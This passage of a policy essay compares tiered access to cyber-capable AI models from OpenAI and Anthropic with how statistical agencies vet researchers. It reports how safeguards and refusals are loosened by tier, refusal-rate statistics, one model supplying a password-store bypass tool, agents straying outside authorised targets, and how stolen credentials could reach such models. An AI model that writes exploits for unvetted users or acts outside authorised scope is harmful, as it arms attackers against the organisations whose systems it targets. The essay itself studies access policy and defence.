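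Competition also affects the rules. Axios reports that many defenders were facing high refusal rates from the leading companies' models. After security researchers told OpenAI about persistent refusals in GPT-5.5-Cyber, the company trained the next version to refuse less. The researchers may well have been right, but a company that can lose customers to a rival has a motive to agree with them that a census office lacks.

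### Earlier proposals for graded access

The idea of giving people partial access to a model predates the 2026 programmes. In *Structured Access* (2022), Toby Shevlane argued that AI developers had focused too narrowly on whether to publish their code and models. They could instead let people use a system at arm's length, ideally through a cloud service, while restricting its uses and preventing users from modifying it. He reasoned that AI software is a tool as well as a piece of information, so a developer can let others use it without handing it over. A secure research data centre similarly lets researchers use records without handing them over, although the researchers still see the records.

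In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023), Benjamin Bucknall and Robert Trager examined how much access outside researchers need to study the safety of AI models. From published research and interviews, they found that too little access often held this work back, but that the amount needed varied widely between fields. They favoured "minimally sufficient access", the least that allows the research to go ahead, which is almost the same as the rule for safe data.

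*Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, applied graded access to security work. It proposed "differential access", or shaping who can use AI cyber capabilities so that defenders gain more than attackers. It set out three approaches, from least to most strict, of promoting access, managing it, and denying it by default, and recommended stricter approaches for riskier capabilities. Even under the strictest, defenders would have priority, so that they could prepare before attackers obtained similar tools.

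In this scheme, how strict access should be depends heavily on how risky the capability is. Ritchie, by contrast, decides the data's level of detail last. The difference makes sense because an agency can prepare a new data extract for each project, whereas an AI company trains a few models a year and has to decide who may use each one. The company can mainly vary the safeguards from user to user.

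### What each tier permits

OpenAI recommends Daybreak Blue as the starting point for most defenders. It covers finding vulnerabilities, reviewing code, analysing malware, responding to incidents and checking that patches work. Even with the filters off, GPT-5.6 Sol still refuses some work, such as penetration testing of live systems. Daybreak Red is for authorised vulnerability research, exploit validation and security testing.

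Anthropic offers the same model families (Mythos, Opus and Sonnet) in all three of its tiers and varies the safeguards by tier. Defense Access covers security operations, incident response, malware analysis and checking whether suspected flaws are real. It has no default user limit, although an individual's approval covers only that person. Red Team Access adds authorised penetration testing, red teaming and writing exploits and other offensive tools, for up to 75 people per organisation.

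Specialized Access allows up to 25. It is for authorised attacks on critical systems, such as flight operating systems, power grids and the infrastructure for transfers between banks, and for research into the most severe techniques. Running a power grid does not by itself qualify a company for it. Anthropic considers Defense Access suitable for most infrastructure operators, so the tier depends on a team's work rather than its employer's importance. Applicants for Specialized Access must also list what they can't do with Red Team Access, much as an agency asks a researcher why she needs exact ages instead of age bands.

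A company can hold several tiers of access. Anthropic advises companies to reserve Specialized Access for the few people whose work is still blocked under Red Team Access, and to give Defense Access to the rest of the security team and to developers who do security work. It advises against giving any of these tiers to anyone else.

Customers can also benefit from a model without operating it. Under Anthropic's rules, an approved security firm may use Claude on a client's behalf if its own staff review the finished work and the client never prompts the model. Firms can apply to sell defensive products on similar terms, but Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model. OpenAI lets approved partners use Blue or Red in security products, managed services and work for clients. Axios names Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks among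 these partners.

### What the completion rates measure

OpenAI's test of advanced cyber requests gives a rough idea of how far apart its tiers are.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol through Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber through Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber through Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

The Next Web correctly treats the figure as a refusal rate. The test measures how often a model complies with a request, not whether the resulting attack would succeed.

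Other results in the same announcement show how different those two things are. In ExploitBench, a model has to turn a flaw in Chrome's V8 engine into a full exploit. With the standard limit of 300 turns, GPT-5.6 Sol through Blue performed best, ahead of GPT-5.6-Cyber, and the gap narrowed when OpenAI allowed 600. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better on ExploitGym, an easier exploit-writing test with fewer protections, and on finding severe new flaws and describing them accurately. It did worse than Sol on a test that combined finding flaws with writing them up. OpenAI attributes this to GPT-5.6-Cyber sometimes writing shorter reports.

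The two models are therefore fairly close in skill, much closer than 2% and 95%, and moving from Blue to Red mostly gives the user a more willing model. Sol presumably cooperated in ExploitBench because the task looked like an exercise. When asked for a tool to bypass the Apple password store, Sol and GPT-5.5-Cyber refused, and only GPT-5.6-Cyber supplied one.

Blue's low score does not make it useless, because the test consists of work that OpenAI mainly intends for Red. A score of 95.0% is not necessarily good either, because the test doesn't distinguish authorised testers' requests from identical requests typed by thieves. A model that became equally helpful to both would score higher. Judging whether a tier was safe would also require knowing how often the wrong people got in and what they then obtained.

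With GPT-6 Cyber, the emphasis has moved to staying within the scope researchers set. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* presents it as a model that finds exploitable flaws within that scope, and the main safety figures Riley reports are for how often the model goes outside it. OpenAI rates the model Critical for cybersecurity, the top level in its Preparedness Framework for classifying dangerous abilities. GPT-5.6-Cyber was rated one level lower, at High.

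GPT-6 Astra, the general-purpose model on which GPT-6 Cyber is based, is also rated Critical. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Cyber beats Astra on most cyber tasks. Irregular, an AI security lab, found the two broadly comparable, though GPT-6 Cyber did better on long tasks with many steps. A company that vetted people only for models with "Cyber" in the name would therefore miss one that is about as capable. OpenAI delayed Astra's release and then gave vetted defenders access first.

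### The tiers against the five safes

The table sets the main conditions of each tier under the five headings, with capability in place of data.

| Tier | Projects | People | Settings | Capability | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue | Authorised defensive work | Approved individuals and organisations | Hardware security keys for individual accounts | General-purpose models; filters off, trained refusals kept | Monitoring |
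| Daybreak Red | Authorised vulnerability research and security testing | Approved individuals and organisations; GPT-6 Cyber at first for a select group | As Blue; approved networks by default for GPT-6 Cyber's programming interface | Specially trained models with fewer refusals | Monitoring |
| Defense Access | Defensive work, including confirming flaws | Individuals and organisations; no default user cap | Multi-factor login; access keys replaced weekly | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet; safeguards adjusted for defence | Data retention, with some exemptions |
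| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks and exploit development | Organisations only; up to 75 users | Adds organisation-controlled devices and limits on outgoing connections | Same model families; safeguards adjusted for offensive work | Data retention, with some exemptions |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure | Organisations only; up to 25 users | Adds single sign-on and malware protection | Same model families; safeguards adjusted for the highest-risk work | Data retention, with some exemptions |

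In Anthropic's rows, the conditions on people and settings tighten as the safeguards on the model loosen, much as an agency sets stricter conditions for a secure centre than for an open file. The outputs column, though, hardly changes from tier to tier, and neither company lists a counterpart to output checking for the tiers with the most dangerous capability.

Anthropic strictly enforces its caps on the number of users. On its developer platform, every administrator counts towards the cap, and an organisation that exceeds it loses access in all its workspaces until it is back within the limit. Having fewer users means fewer accounts for a thief to take over and fewer people to bribe, but the number of users is a poor guide to how much they can do. OpenAI's developer page for the Red model lists limits of 500 to 15,000 requests a minute, and a customer's limit rises automatically as it sends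 more requests and spends more money. An agency that admits 25 researchers to a secure centre knows roughly how much they can read in a week, whereas 25 people with an exploit-capable model may each be running dozens of agents, overnight and at weekends.

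## Safe people: checking the individual

A few people can do a great deal with an exploit-capable model, so it matters who they are. Statistical agencies have the same concern about users of their secure centres, but British and American agencies check for quite different things.

### Becoming an accredited researcher in the UK

The UK Statistics Authority's *Research Code of Practice and Accreditation Criteria* sets out the criteria for accreditation under the Digital Economy Act 2017. A researcher needs a degree with a significant proportion of mathematics or statistics, or at least three years' experience of quantitative research. ONS, which handles applications, also expects the degree to be a lower second (2:2) or better. After ONS staff check the applicant's qualifications or experience, she takes the free Safe Researcher Training course, passes a test and accepts a declaration committing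 her to protect the data. Full status lasts five years, and she has to pass the test again to renew it.

These criteria are mostly about competence. The Authority takes steps to confirm each applicant's identity, but the criteria don't include a criminal record check or an interview. Researchers only have to disclose anything they think counts against them, so the Authority relies on their honesty about their past. Under the same code, however, the staff who prepare and host the data should have security clearance.

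A junior analyst with a history degree can apply for provisional status, which lasts three years. She takes the same training and test as applicants for full status, and a fully accredited colleague at the same organisation must direct her work and take responsibility for any breach. The UK Statistics Authority's *Provisional Accredited Researcher Application Guidance* (2021) limits her to projects with that colleague, who must explain what her skills will contribute. She can apply for full status as soon as she qualifies.

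### Special Sworn Status in the United States

American researchers use confidential census records through Federal Statistical Research Data Centers, secure facilities that the Census Bureau runs with universities and other partners. Researchers need Special Sworn Status, which they can apply for only after the bureau has approved their project, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Restricted-Use Data Application Process*.

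She provides fingerprints and a notarised document, then fills in a form covering her past addresses, foreign travel, education, jobs and referees. Bureau staff review the file first. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, a federal agency that carries out background investigations, then completes the review and interviews her in person. She need not be a US citizen, but she must have lived in the country for three of the past five years and belong to a US-based institution. If she passes, she takes a lifelong oath of confidentiality.

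Researchers renew their status and repeat their security training every year, according to the Federal Statistical Research Data Centers' *The Researcher Handbook* (2026). Everyone takes the course on federal tax records, even people whose projects don't involve those records, because they might see some by accident in the lab. New researchers have to start inside a facility, and some can work remotely once they have experience there.

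The published requirements for American sworn status don't include a degree, though reviewers consider the team's expertise when they judge whether its project is feasible. The American scheme therefore puts far more effort into checking a person's background than the British one, which concentrates on whether she knows how to handle the data.

### What the training is for

Felix Ritchie and Elizabeth Green designed the British course for ONS in 2017. Green and Ritchie (2023), in *Using Pedagogical and Psychological Insights to Train Analysts Using Confidential Data*, describe the risk of malicious misuse by genuine researchers as "vanishingly small". They worry more about mistakes and about researchers who break a rule because it is a nuisance.

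*What is a Safe Person?*, a page on a website about the Five Safes framework, lists some of the excuses researchers have given for breaking the rules. One researcher gave an unauthorised colleague access because "They are working with me; I trust them." Another moved data improperly because she would not otherwise finish her paper at a conference.

Earlier courses mostly taught researchers the law and the penalties for breaking it. Green and Ritchie call this the policing model and sum up its message as "Be grateful, be careful, or you'll go to jail". They think it works badly on academics, who care mainly about their research. Green, Ritchie and Tilbrook, in *Teaching researchers about data protection law*, add that researchers don't find the threat of prosecution credible and that it makes honest people feel distrusted. Their course puts more weight on reputation and on keeping access to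 data and funding.

The course is mostly exercises. It opens with a quiz in which several answers are defensible. Trainees answer alone, agree on answers with a neighbour and then argue them out as a class. In another exercise, they receive cards showing film characters with short descriptions, such as a friendly person who will break rules for a good cause, and decide whom they would want on a team handling confidential data.

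Two of the cards are labelled only "Professor" and "PhD student". The sensible answer to both is "unsure", but civil servants tend to trust the professor, while academics, when pressed, are much more likely to trust the student. The exercise is meant to show trainees how easily they might overlook a bad habit in someone they admire.

Trainees also discuss the data owners' fears, so that the rules make more sense. The hope is that a researcher who sees the agency as a partner will ask for help when a rule gets in her way and admit her mistakes.

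### Does it change behaviour?

There is little evidence on whether the training works. About 5% of trainees fail the test, a rate that has barely changed since the course began and differs little between the organisations that teach it. Green and Ritchie take the steady scores as a sign that the material is robust. But they also report that many trainers drifted back to ordinary lessons with right and wrong answers. If scores stayed steady anyway, the test may not measure what is distinctive about the course.

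Passing a test also doesn't guarantee good behaviour afterwards, and Green and Ritchie acknowledge that none of the organisations providing data services collects formal figures on that behaviour. Their best evidence comes from a project team of about fifteen people whom they had trained in a similar way. Three years later, the team members remembered almost nothing specific from the training, but they had absorbed its attitudes and were passing them on. This is encouraging, but the group was tiny and the account comes from its trainers.

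Wiltshire (2024), in *Developing canonical 'safe researcher' training materials for trusted research environments*, reports that colleagues see better attitudes and safer results where researchers have had such training. She has taught the British course for years and adapted it for use elsewhere in Europe, but she too knew of no formal research into whether it works.

Even the claim that malicious misuse is rare is hard to check. Green and colleagues point out that breaches of confidentiality are very difficult to prove and that data holders have reason not to publicise them. Breaches of procedure, which are easier to prove, are "not very unusual". The known cases fit the view that carelessness is the main problem, but they would not include deliberate misuse by someone careful enough to avoid detection.

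### What the AI companies check

The AI companies first check an individual applicant's identity. Anthropic uses an outside firm, Persona, to examine a physical photo ID, and may ask for a live selfie. OpenAI checks a government ID and runs the "know your customer" screening that banks use for new clients, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. It rejects anyone under 18. When deciding what access to approve, OpenAI considers the intended use and how much the applicant could improve others' security.

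Individuals on OpenAI's programme also need a hardware security key, a small device that proves to the site that its holder is signing in. Existing users had until 1 October 2026 to add one, almost eight months after the programme opened.

Proof of skill matters most for offensive work, which both companies normally reserve for organisations. A company's own red team can support its application to Anthropic with its members' certificates, such as the OSCP, which tests practical hacking, or with public research, conference talks or a redacted test report. A penetration-testing firm can show a recent CVE credit, which names it as the finder of a flaw in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Anthropic prefers evidence it can confirm independently, and a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. The organisation must also attest to background checks.

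Google relies even more on the employer. According to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, Google runs background checks on the organisations that apply, then requires them to track their employees' access and use.

These checks concern who someone is, whether she can do the work, whether she means well, and whether anyone else can use her account. The table gives a rough judgement of how much each check helps with each of these, and includes the British training for comparison.

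| Check | Identity | Competence | Good intent | Account security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo ID and live selfie | Strong | None | Slight; puts off people who need to stay anonymous | None after sign-up |
| Hardware security key | None | None | None | Strong |
| Offensive-security certificate | Some, if the name matches | Strong for hacking skill | Slight | None |
| Credited vulnerability report | Some, if the name matches | Strong for that type of flaw | Some; the finder reported it | None |
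| Public research and talks | Some | Some | Slight | None |
| Background check | Some | Slight | Some, but only for past conduct | None |
| Safe Researcher Training | None | Some; knowledge of the rules | Unproven | Slight |

Evidence is weakest on an applicant's intent. The best evidence is probably a vulnerability report credited to the applicant, because it shows that she told the people who could fix the flaw when she could have sold it. But she may have sold other flaws.

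Identity is easier to establish, though identity checks can fail too. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected Daybreak Blue accounts and invited their owners to apply again. Even a perfect identity check would let in a criminal who used his own passport and had no record.

### The insider objection

Culnane and colleagues argue that no check can permanently establish that a person is safe, because people's motives keep changing after they pass it. They add that many breaches come from curiosity, such as looking up a neighbour or a partner, and that the temptation grows when people are unlikely to be caught.

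They name no one in their point about security agencies, but an obvious example is Edward Snowden, who held a top-secret clearance when he copied US National Security Agency files and gave them to journalists in 2013. Cases like his show that vetting can fail, but not how often, or whether unvetted people would have behaved any better. More than 3,000 researchers had taken the British course when Green and colleagues wrote that genuine breaches of confidentiality were extremely rare. If that is even roughly right, the objection is a poor reason to close the data centres.

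The argument against relying on vetting is stronger for exploit-capable models, because they attract different applicants. Few criminals would take a statistics course to get access to survey data on people's pay. A working exploit can be sold or used to extort money from a hospital, so some criminals will think a false application is worth the effort. An honest tester who later gets into debt or falls out with an employer also has more to gain from misusing a model than an economist has from misusing survey data.

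Renewal would help only a little. Neither the British test, taken every five years, nor America's annual training would reveal a grudge. Culnane and colleagues more usefully suggest that regular audits produce safer people, since users who expect someone to notice misuse are less likely to attempt it. An AI company can audit its users by keeping and reviewing their requests to the model. A tester tempted to look around her former employer's network would then have to type a request that the company might read.

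### A bug hunter with no degree or employer

A woman might have left school at seventeen and live on bug bounties, the rewards companies pay outsiders who report flaws. She might have several CVE credits and no employer.

She would probably qualify under rules modelled on the British ones. Three years' relevant experience would count in place of the degree, and the 2021 guidance lets people apply in a private capacity by writing "none" where the form asks for an organisation. However, ONS's current instructions for opening an account ask for an organisation's name and email address. Rules modelled on the American ones would exclude her because she has no institution.

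She can apply for Anthropic's Defense Access or OpenAI's Daybreak Blue without a certificate or a CVE credit. If she passes the identity check and sets up her account properly, she has a good chance of getting in. But she can't apply for the tiers that cover writing exploits, however good she is. Anthropic asks for proof of skill in those tiers but accepts it only from organisations. Her record is some of the best evidence of competence and intent that an applicant could offer, but it can't get her the access it is most relevant to.

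Caution about freelancers is reasonable because they have no manager to notice misconduct. But a rule that ignores their records mainly excludes people without employers, some of whom are safer than people who have one.

### A certified tester whose account is stolen

In the second case, a tester has an OSCP certificate, a clean background check and a job at an approved security firm. A thief sends her a link to a fake sign-in page. If she signs in with a password and a code from a text message, he can type both into the real site a few seconds later and use the model under her name, even though all the facts in her application are still true.

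A hardware key stops this attack because it responds only to the genuine site, and the secret inside it never leaves the device. OpenAI's Advanced Account Security, which individual members must turn on, also disables passwords, codes sent by text or email, and account recovery by email, so the thief would gain nothing by taking over her phone number or inbox. Anyone who starts a recovery with a saved recovery key has to wait 48 hours, and support staff can't bypass the system, so the thief can't persuade them to let him in. However, an honest user who loses all her keys may lose the account for good.

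This tester, however, gets her access through her firm, and OpenAI lets organisations attest instead that their own sign-in is phishing-resistant. Anthropic requires the same assurance for Red Team Access, but its Defense Access accepts weaker forms of multi-factor login until 15 December 2026.

Software often signs in with an access key, a long string of characters that works without the device on her desk. Although Anthropic requires these keys to be replaced weekly, a thief with a fresh one could run a team of agents for days, so the company is sensible to stop accepting them for Defense Access on 15 December. Malware on her laptop could also take over a session she has already opened, a risk that OpenAI's shorter sessions reduce but don't remove.

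A sign-in key can't stop an approved researcher from signing in and then handing the laptop to an unapproved colleague she trusts. The British training warns against this shortcut.

### Would training and provisional status transfer?

OpenAI's and Anthropic's published entry requirements don't appear to include a course or a test. Applicants describe their work and accept the terms. The lack of a course or test may not matter much for hacking skill, since the certificates cover it. But being certified to break into systems doesn't show that someone running twenty agents can keep them from breaking into the wrong system.

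A short course could deal with that. It might cover how to write down the permitted targets before starting an agent, how to confirm that an address belongs to the client, and what to do if an agent goes outside its permitted targets. The British course takes half a day, and Wiltshire notes that researchers who train with one data service can carry their trained status to others. AI companies could likewise share a course, so that testers would have to take it only once.

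Reproducing the partnership would be harder. Researchers at a secure centre deal with a support team, and American ones have a local administrator who helps with their applications. If OpenAI rejects a bug hunter's identity check, its support staff can't give her details of the checks behind the result, and she is unlikely to feel like a partner. Good teaching is also hard to scale. Even the British trainers resisted the discussions, and one asked "why can't we just tell them what the rule is?" An online slideshow with a box to tick could be given to thousands of users, but it would probably achieve very little.

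Provisional status looks easier to copy, at least for junior staff at security firms. Once Anthropic has approved a firm for Red Team Access, an administrator can add anyone on the named team, up to the limit, without a new application. A new recruit can therefore get the same access as the most experienced tester. Under a provisional scheme, a senior colleague would have to approve the recruit's targets, read the logs and take responsibility for the results. That is more work than supervising a junior economist, because the agents may run all night, but the firm already has people who know what to look for.

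A scheme that required a supervisor at the same employer would not help the bug hunter. The American practice of starting everyone inside the facility is a better model for her. New users could begin on practice systems hosted by the AI company and move on to real targets after a few months without trouble. Anthropic already gives some applicants a lower tier while it considers them for a higher one, but its published criteria for moving up concern documents and authorisation, not how applicants used the access they had. A trial period would probably catch careless users, though a patient criminal could behave well until it ended.

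## What the sponsoring institution vouches for

A self-employed bug hunter can't get the tiers that cover writing exploits, but a new recruit at an approved security firm can, because the recruit has a sponsoring institution. Statistical agencies usually require one as well, though they don't all want the same thing from it. An institution that vouches for someone may be promising to do any of the following:

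- confirm that she works there
- supervise her
- bear the consequences if she breaks the rules

A personnel office can confirm a researcher's job from the payroll in a minute, but the agency can't learn from this how she will behave. Supervision takes time every week, because a manager has to know what she is doing with the data and step in when she handles it badly. Bearing the consequences takes no effort until something goes wrong, but then the institution may lose its own access or face a claim for breach of contract. That risk gives it a reason to supervise her properly.

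An agency can easily get one of these promises without the others. For example, a university may confirm that a visiting fellow is affiliated with it even though nobody in the department has ever looked at her work.

### When the files leave the agency

*Commission Regulation (EU) No 557/2013* (2013) lets Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, give researchers confidential microdata only at the request of a recognised research entity. The entity can be a university, a research institute or the research department of a bank or public body. To be recognised, it must show that research is part of its purpose, that it has a record of publishing good work, that it reaches its conclusions independently and that it can keep data secure. Eurostat publishes the list of recognised entities and regularly reassesses them.

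Someone with authority to commit the whole institution, such as a university's chancellor, signs a confidentiality undertaking. It covers every researcher who will see the data and sets out their obligations and the sanctions for a breach. According to Eurostat's *How to apply for microdata access?* (2024), recognition takes around four weeks, and an institution needs to apply for it only once. Each later research proposal names the people who will use the data, and each of them signs an individual confidentiality declaration. A contact person at the institution countersigns the proposal to confirm that everyone named works there or has a formal link to it.

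Eurostat counts a researcher as linked to an institution only if the institution can discipline her for misusing the data, whether through negligence or on purpose. Employees easily meet this test. Contractors qualify only in justified cases, and a PhD student needs a supervisor who works at the institution and acts as principal researcher. This is better than relying on a job title or an email address because it establishes that the institution has some power over the researcher, though not that anyone monitors her.

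Eurostat has good reason to ask for so much because some of the data leave its control. Researchers can download partly anonymised files, whose security then depends on the university's computers and habits. The more detailed files stay in a room on Eurostat's premises in Luxembourg or at access points it has accredited.

Eurostat checks the researchers for every proposal, but it checks their organisation only when the organisation first applies and at regular reassessments. Other bodies can reuse Eurostat's recognition of an institution. Under its *Guidelines for the assessment of research entities, applicants and research proposals* (2021), the European Investment Fund, which finances small businesses, gives confidential data only to entities that Eurostat has recognised. This saves paperwork, but any mistake Eurostat makes will carry over to the fund.

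### When the agency does its own watching

American universities promise much less when they host a Federal Statistical Research Data Center. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Guidelines for the Development and Operation* (2017) require the host to provide a secure room and pay the running costs. These include the salaries of an executive director, typically one of its own academics, and of an administrator who works for the Census Bureau. The bureau screens the researchers, swears them in, keeps the data on its own servers and logs what users do. The Department of Commerce's security office inspects the room before it opens and periodically afterwards.

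The host therefore mainly provides access to a facility rather than guaranteeing researchers' conduct, although it can turn people away. Under the U.S. Census Bureau's *FSRDC Research Proposal Guidelines* (2026), the executive director should approve the team before it submits a proposal. Researchers should give a work or school email address, and doctoral students name their main adviser as co-principal investigator. The bureau recommends that the adviser also apply for Special Sworn Status. This gives students some supervision, but a researcher who breaks the rules violates an oath she took herself.

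The researcher doesn't have to work for the host, since the host doesn't have to control her. The Boston centre operates under an agreement between the Census Bureau and the National Bureau of Economic Research, a private research organisation. Boston University's *BU Establishes Membership with Boston Federal Statistical Research Data Center* announced a two-year agreement that lets the university's researchers use the centre. Other institutions share a centre's costs through a consortium. America's DataHub (2023) describes the members as nearby research institutions that pay dues and get the administrator's help finding data and writing proposals.

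Access then depends partly on what an employer can afford. Hosts may charge fees, and the U.S. Census Bureau lists several arrangements they have tried, such as charging only outsiders, letting graduate students in free or giving each consortium member a quota. A university with no centre nearby can't just build one, because the network is not accepting applications for new sites and has no date for reopening them, according to the Bureau's *FSRDC Access at Your Institution*, last revised in December 2024. Unequal access was enough of a concern that a University of Michigan project to widen access received $499,406, according to America's DataHub's *Expanding Equitable Access to Restricted-Use Data* (2023).

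The Bureau of Labor Statistics, another American agency, gives the university a bigger role. Its *Memorandum of Understanding* for remote access is an agreement with the institution itself, which it calls "the recipient". This makes sense for remote work, because no government employee is on site to notice a problem, so the agency needs the institution to promise more.

### When the institution is the user

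Australia's Data Availability and Transparency Act 2022 goes further still and accredits organisations as the users of the data. The Australian Department of Finance's *Statutory Review of the Data Availability and Transparency Act 2022* (2025) lists federal, state and territory bodies and Australian universities as eligible to apply. A professor gets data through her university's accreditation, so in principle the university makes all three promises for her.

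The scheme hasn't produced much sharing. IDM's *Sharing Law Under Scrutiny as Government Reveals Minimal Uptake* reported in 2025 that it had led to eight agreements in three years, all for one project, the National Disability Data Asset. According to iTnews' *Government data sharing law falls flat*, the statutory review found that one likely reason was that agencies holding data often declined requests without clear justification, even for de-identified data. The Act lets them refuse "for any reason", and the user has no right of redress.

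A university could therefore go through accreditation and still be refused data. Accreditation is supposed to save the data holder from repeating someone else's checks, but it can't make a nervous official approve access. An AI company is instead tempted to approve firms too readily, because each one is a paying customer.

Private companies and charities remain outside the scheme. Mondaq's *Review of the Data Availability and Transparency Act* quotes a proposal from the Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, to admit them gradually, starting with private organisations and research that has social aims. The final review recommended keeping the Act but changing it significantly, according to Holding Redlich's *The future of the Data Availability and Transparency Act* (2026). The Act expires in April 2027 unless Parliament intervenes.

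### When affiliation is an entry condition

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (2022) lets "vetted researchers" request unpublished data from the largest online platforms and search engines to study risks such as the spread of illegal content. A national regulator decides who qualifies. An applicant must show that she is affiliated with a research organisation, which generally means a university or another body that does research on a non-profit basis or in the public interest. A campaign group can qualify if it does scientific research to support a public-interest mission.

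Article 40 puts most of the other conditions on the researcher. She must be independent of commercial interests, disclose her funding and show that she can keep the data secure. Unlike Eurostat's regulation, the article itself doesn't require her organisation to sign an undertaking. Her affiliation is mainly evidence that she is a genuine researcher.

The Act waives the requirement to belong to a research organisation when the data are already public on a platform. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program similarly admits individuals to its lowest tier, Defense Access. That is a bigger concession, because the tier includes Mythos models, whereas anyone can already see public posts.

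The table shows roughly where each scheme puts the three responsibilities, with Anthropic's upper tiers for comparison.

| Scheme | Confirming affiliation | Supervising | Bearing the consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurostat microdata | Institution's contact person | Institution | Institution and researcher, who both sign |
| US Census Bureau centres | Researcher gives a work or school address; host approves the team | Mainly the bureau | Mainly the researcher, under oath |
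| Australia's 2022 Act | Accredited body | Accredited body | Accredited body |
| Digital Services Act, Article 40 | Researcher supplies the evidence | Researcher and her organisation | Mainly the researcher, who can lose her access |
| Red Team and Specialized Access | Organisation's administrator | Organisation, with some monitoring by Anthropic | Organisation, which can lose its access |

### Customer, sponsor and supervisor

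Anthropic takes one application from each organisation. An owner or administrator of the organisation's account must submit it, giving the organisation's legal name, address and registration number. Once the application is approved, an administrator decides who gets access. In the two upper tiers, the administrator can add only members of the team named in the application, and they must all meet the tier's security requirements.

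An in-house red team tells Anthropic its name, its leader and roughly how many people it has. Eurostat asks for every researcher's name and signature, and for the institution's undertaking from someone senior, such as a chancellor. An account administrator, by contrast, could be a fairly junior member of the IT department. Anthropic comes closer to Eurostat's practice when a firm wants to use Claude in a service for its clients, because the firm must then give the name and title of a company officer who signs off.

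Anthropic's Team plan offers only Defense Access, and administrators cannot limit it to particular users. If a company has twenty people on the plan and three do security work, all twenty get access. A larger customer on the Enterprise plan can limit access to particular roles.

The organisation pays for the model, vouches to Anthropic that its staff are suitable, and supervises their use of it. These roles conflict. A security firm that is behind schedule on a client's test wants its staff to have access immediately, and the manager who should judge whether a new recruit is ready may also have promised the client a report by Friday.

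American hosts have a similar conflict of interest, because they pay for a data centre and want their own academics to use it. But the government decides whether a researcher can be trusted and has an employee in the same building, while Anthropic's customers make more of these decisions themselves.

### Attestation is not audit

When a company attests to a security control, it declares that the control is in place, whereas in an audit someone else checks. For Red Team Access, Anthropic asks organisations to attest to phishing-resistant login, accounts on the company's own domain, devices the organisation controls, limits on outgoing connections and background checks. Specialized Access adds single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection.

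Anthropic can enforce some rules through its own software. On its developer platform, it counts the users in the upper tiers and keeps a workspace inactive until its settings meet the requirements. Those tiers also require administrators to turn off access keys on the platform. But Anthropic would struggle to tell from its servers whether a laptop belongs to the sponsoring company or whether anyone called a tester's last employer. Its published requirements also don't define a background check, so one firm could commission a criminal-record search, another could spend ten minutes on a search engine, and both might attest in good faith that they had done the check.

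Some applicants do have to provide outside evidence. An in-house red team can submit a current ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, which shows that an assessor has examined the organisation's information security management, or a SOC 2 Type II report, in which an auditor tests whether controls worked over a period of months. These audits may not cover the laptops that the red team uses for Claude. The organisation can also avoid these audits by submitting the cybersecurity section of its annual report or by showing that it has run a paid bug bounty programme for at least a year.

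Attestation still has some value. The company has to read the list of requirements, and if its statement is false, Anthropic has a clear reason to remove the company from the programme. Attestation wouldn't stop a company that meant to deceive Anthropic. But the more common problem is probably a company that gives wrong answers in good faith, for example because the person filling in the form doesn't know that two of the testers work from their own laptops. An inspector might find that out in an afternoon.

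This matters more where Anthropic can't review what users do. Organisations with an exemption from data retention can use the programme for their own security work without Anthropic keeping their prompts and responses. There may be good commercial reasons for the exemption, since the prompts could describe unpatched flaws in the customer's systems. But it leaves most of the supervision to the customer, who has only attested to having the controls in place. If Anthropic is to inspect anyone, it should start with these organisations.

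Even an honest sponsor may be unable to keep its promises, because its government could order it to lend out the testers it promised to supervise. Under an earlier version of Anthropic's programme rules, from October, the company considers an applicant's legal environment, including the risk that someone could compel the applicant to hand over access. The company is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers, because they may pass the capability on. Eurostat likewise has a separate undertaking for institutions in countries whose data-protection law the EU has not found adequate.

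### The case for relying on employers

An employer knows things that Anthropic can't find out. If a tester asks Claude to attack a particular server, Anthropic sees an address and perhaps a claim that the owner has agreed to the test. The tester's manager knows which client the firm is testing this week and can ask why she is working on anything else. The manager may also know that she has just lost a promotion or that she always skips the paperwork.

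The employer also has a reputation to protect. If an employee broke into a stranger's network, a testing firm could lose clients as well as access to the model. A freelancer who misbehaves might open another account under a friend's name, but a firm with forty staff and well-known customers can't easily start again. The firm can also set rules for its staff, such as requiring two of them to approve each target.

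Relying on employers also saves Anthropic from having to vet up to 75 people at every firm with Red Team Access and update the list as people join and leave. Most of those checks would repeat what a careful employer has already done.

However, a firm that fears losing access for its whole team may prefer to deal privately with a tester who attacked the wrong server rather than report the attack. Eurostat relies less on the institution because it also has every researcher sign a personal declaration. Anthropic could easily do the same. The declaration wouldn't stop a criminal, but it would make clear to honest testers that the rules apply to them as well as to their employer.

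### Who gets left out

Requiring a sponsoring organisation keeps out some of the people best placed to use the model well. Curious people with no employer in the security industry find many flaws, and open-source maintainers often look after important software in their spare time. Defense Access covers much of what they need, but not exploit development.

Among organisations, the large ones have the easier time. A big listed company probably has an annual report with a section on cybersecurity already. A well-known testing firm may need only one proof in its own name, such as full membership of FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, or accreditation from CREST, which assesses testing companies. Anthropic requires a smaller testing firm without such a proof to have all of the following:

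- a business registration at least one year old
- public information about its testing services
- at least two testers with offensive-security certificates
- a redacted statement of work, test report or client reference from the past twelve months

Each requirement is reasonable. The one-year rule would delay a criminal who registers a shell company, and requiring two testers means that one might notice if the other misuses the access. Together, though, the requirements exclude skilled testers who work alone and any firm in its first year.

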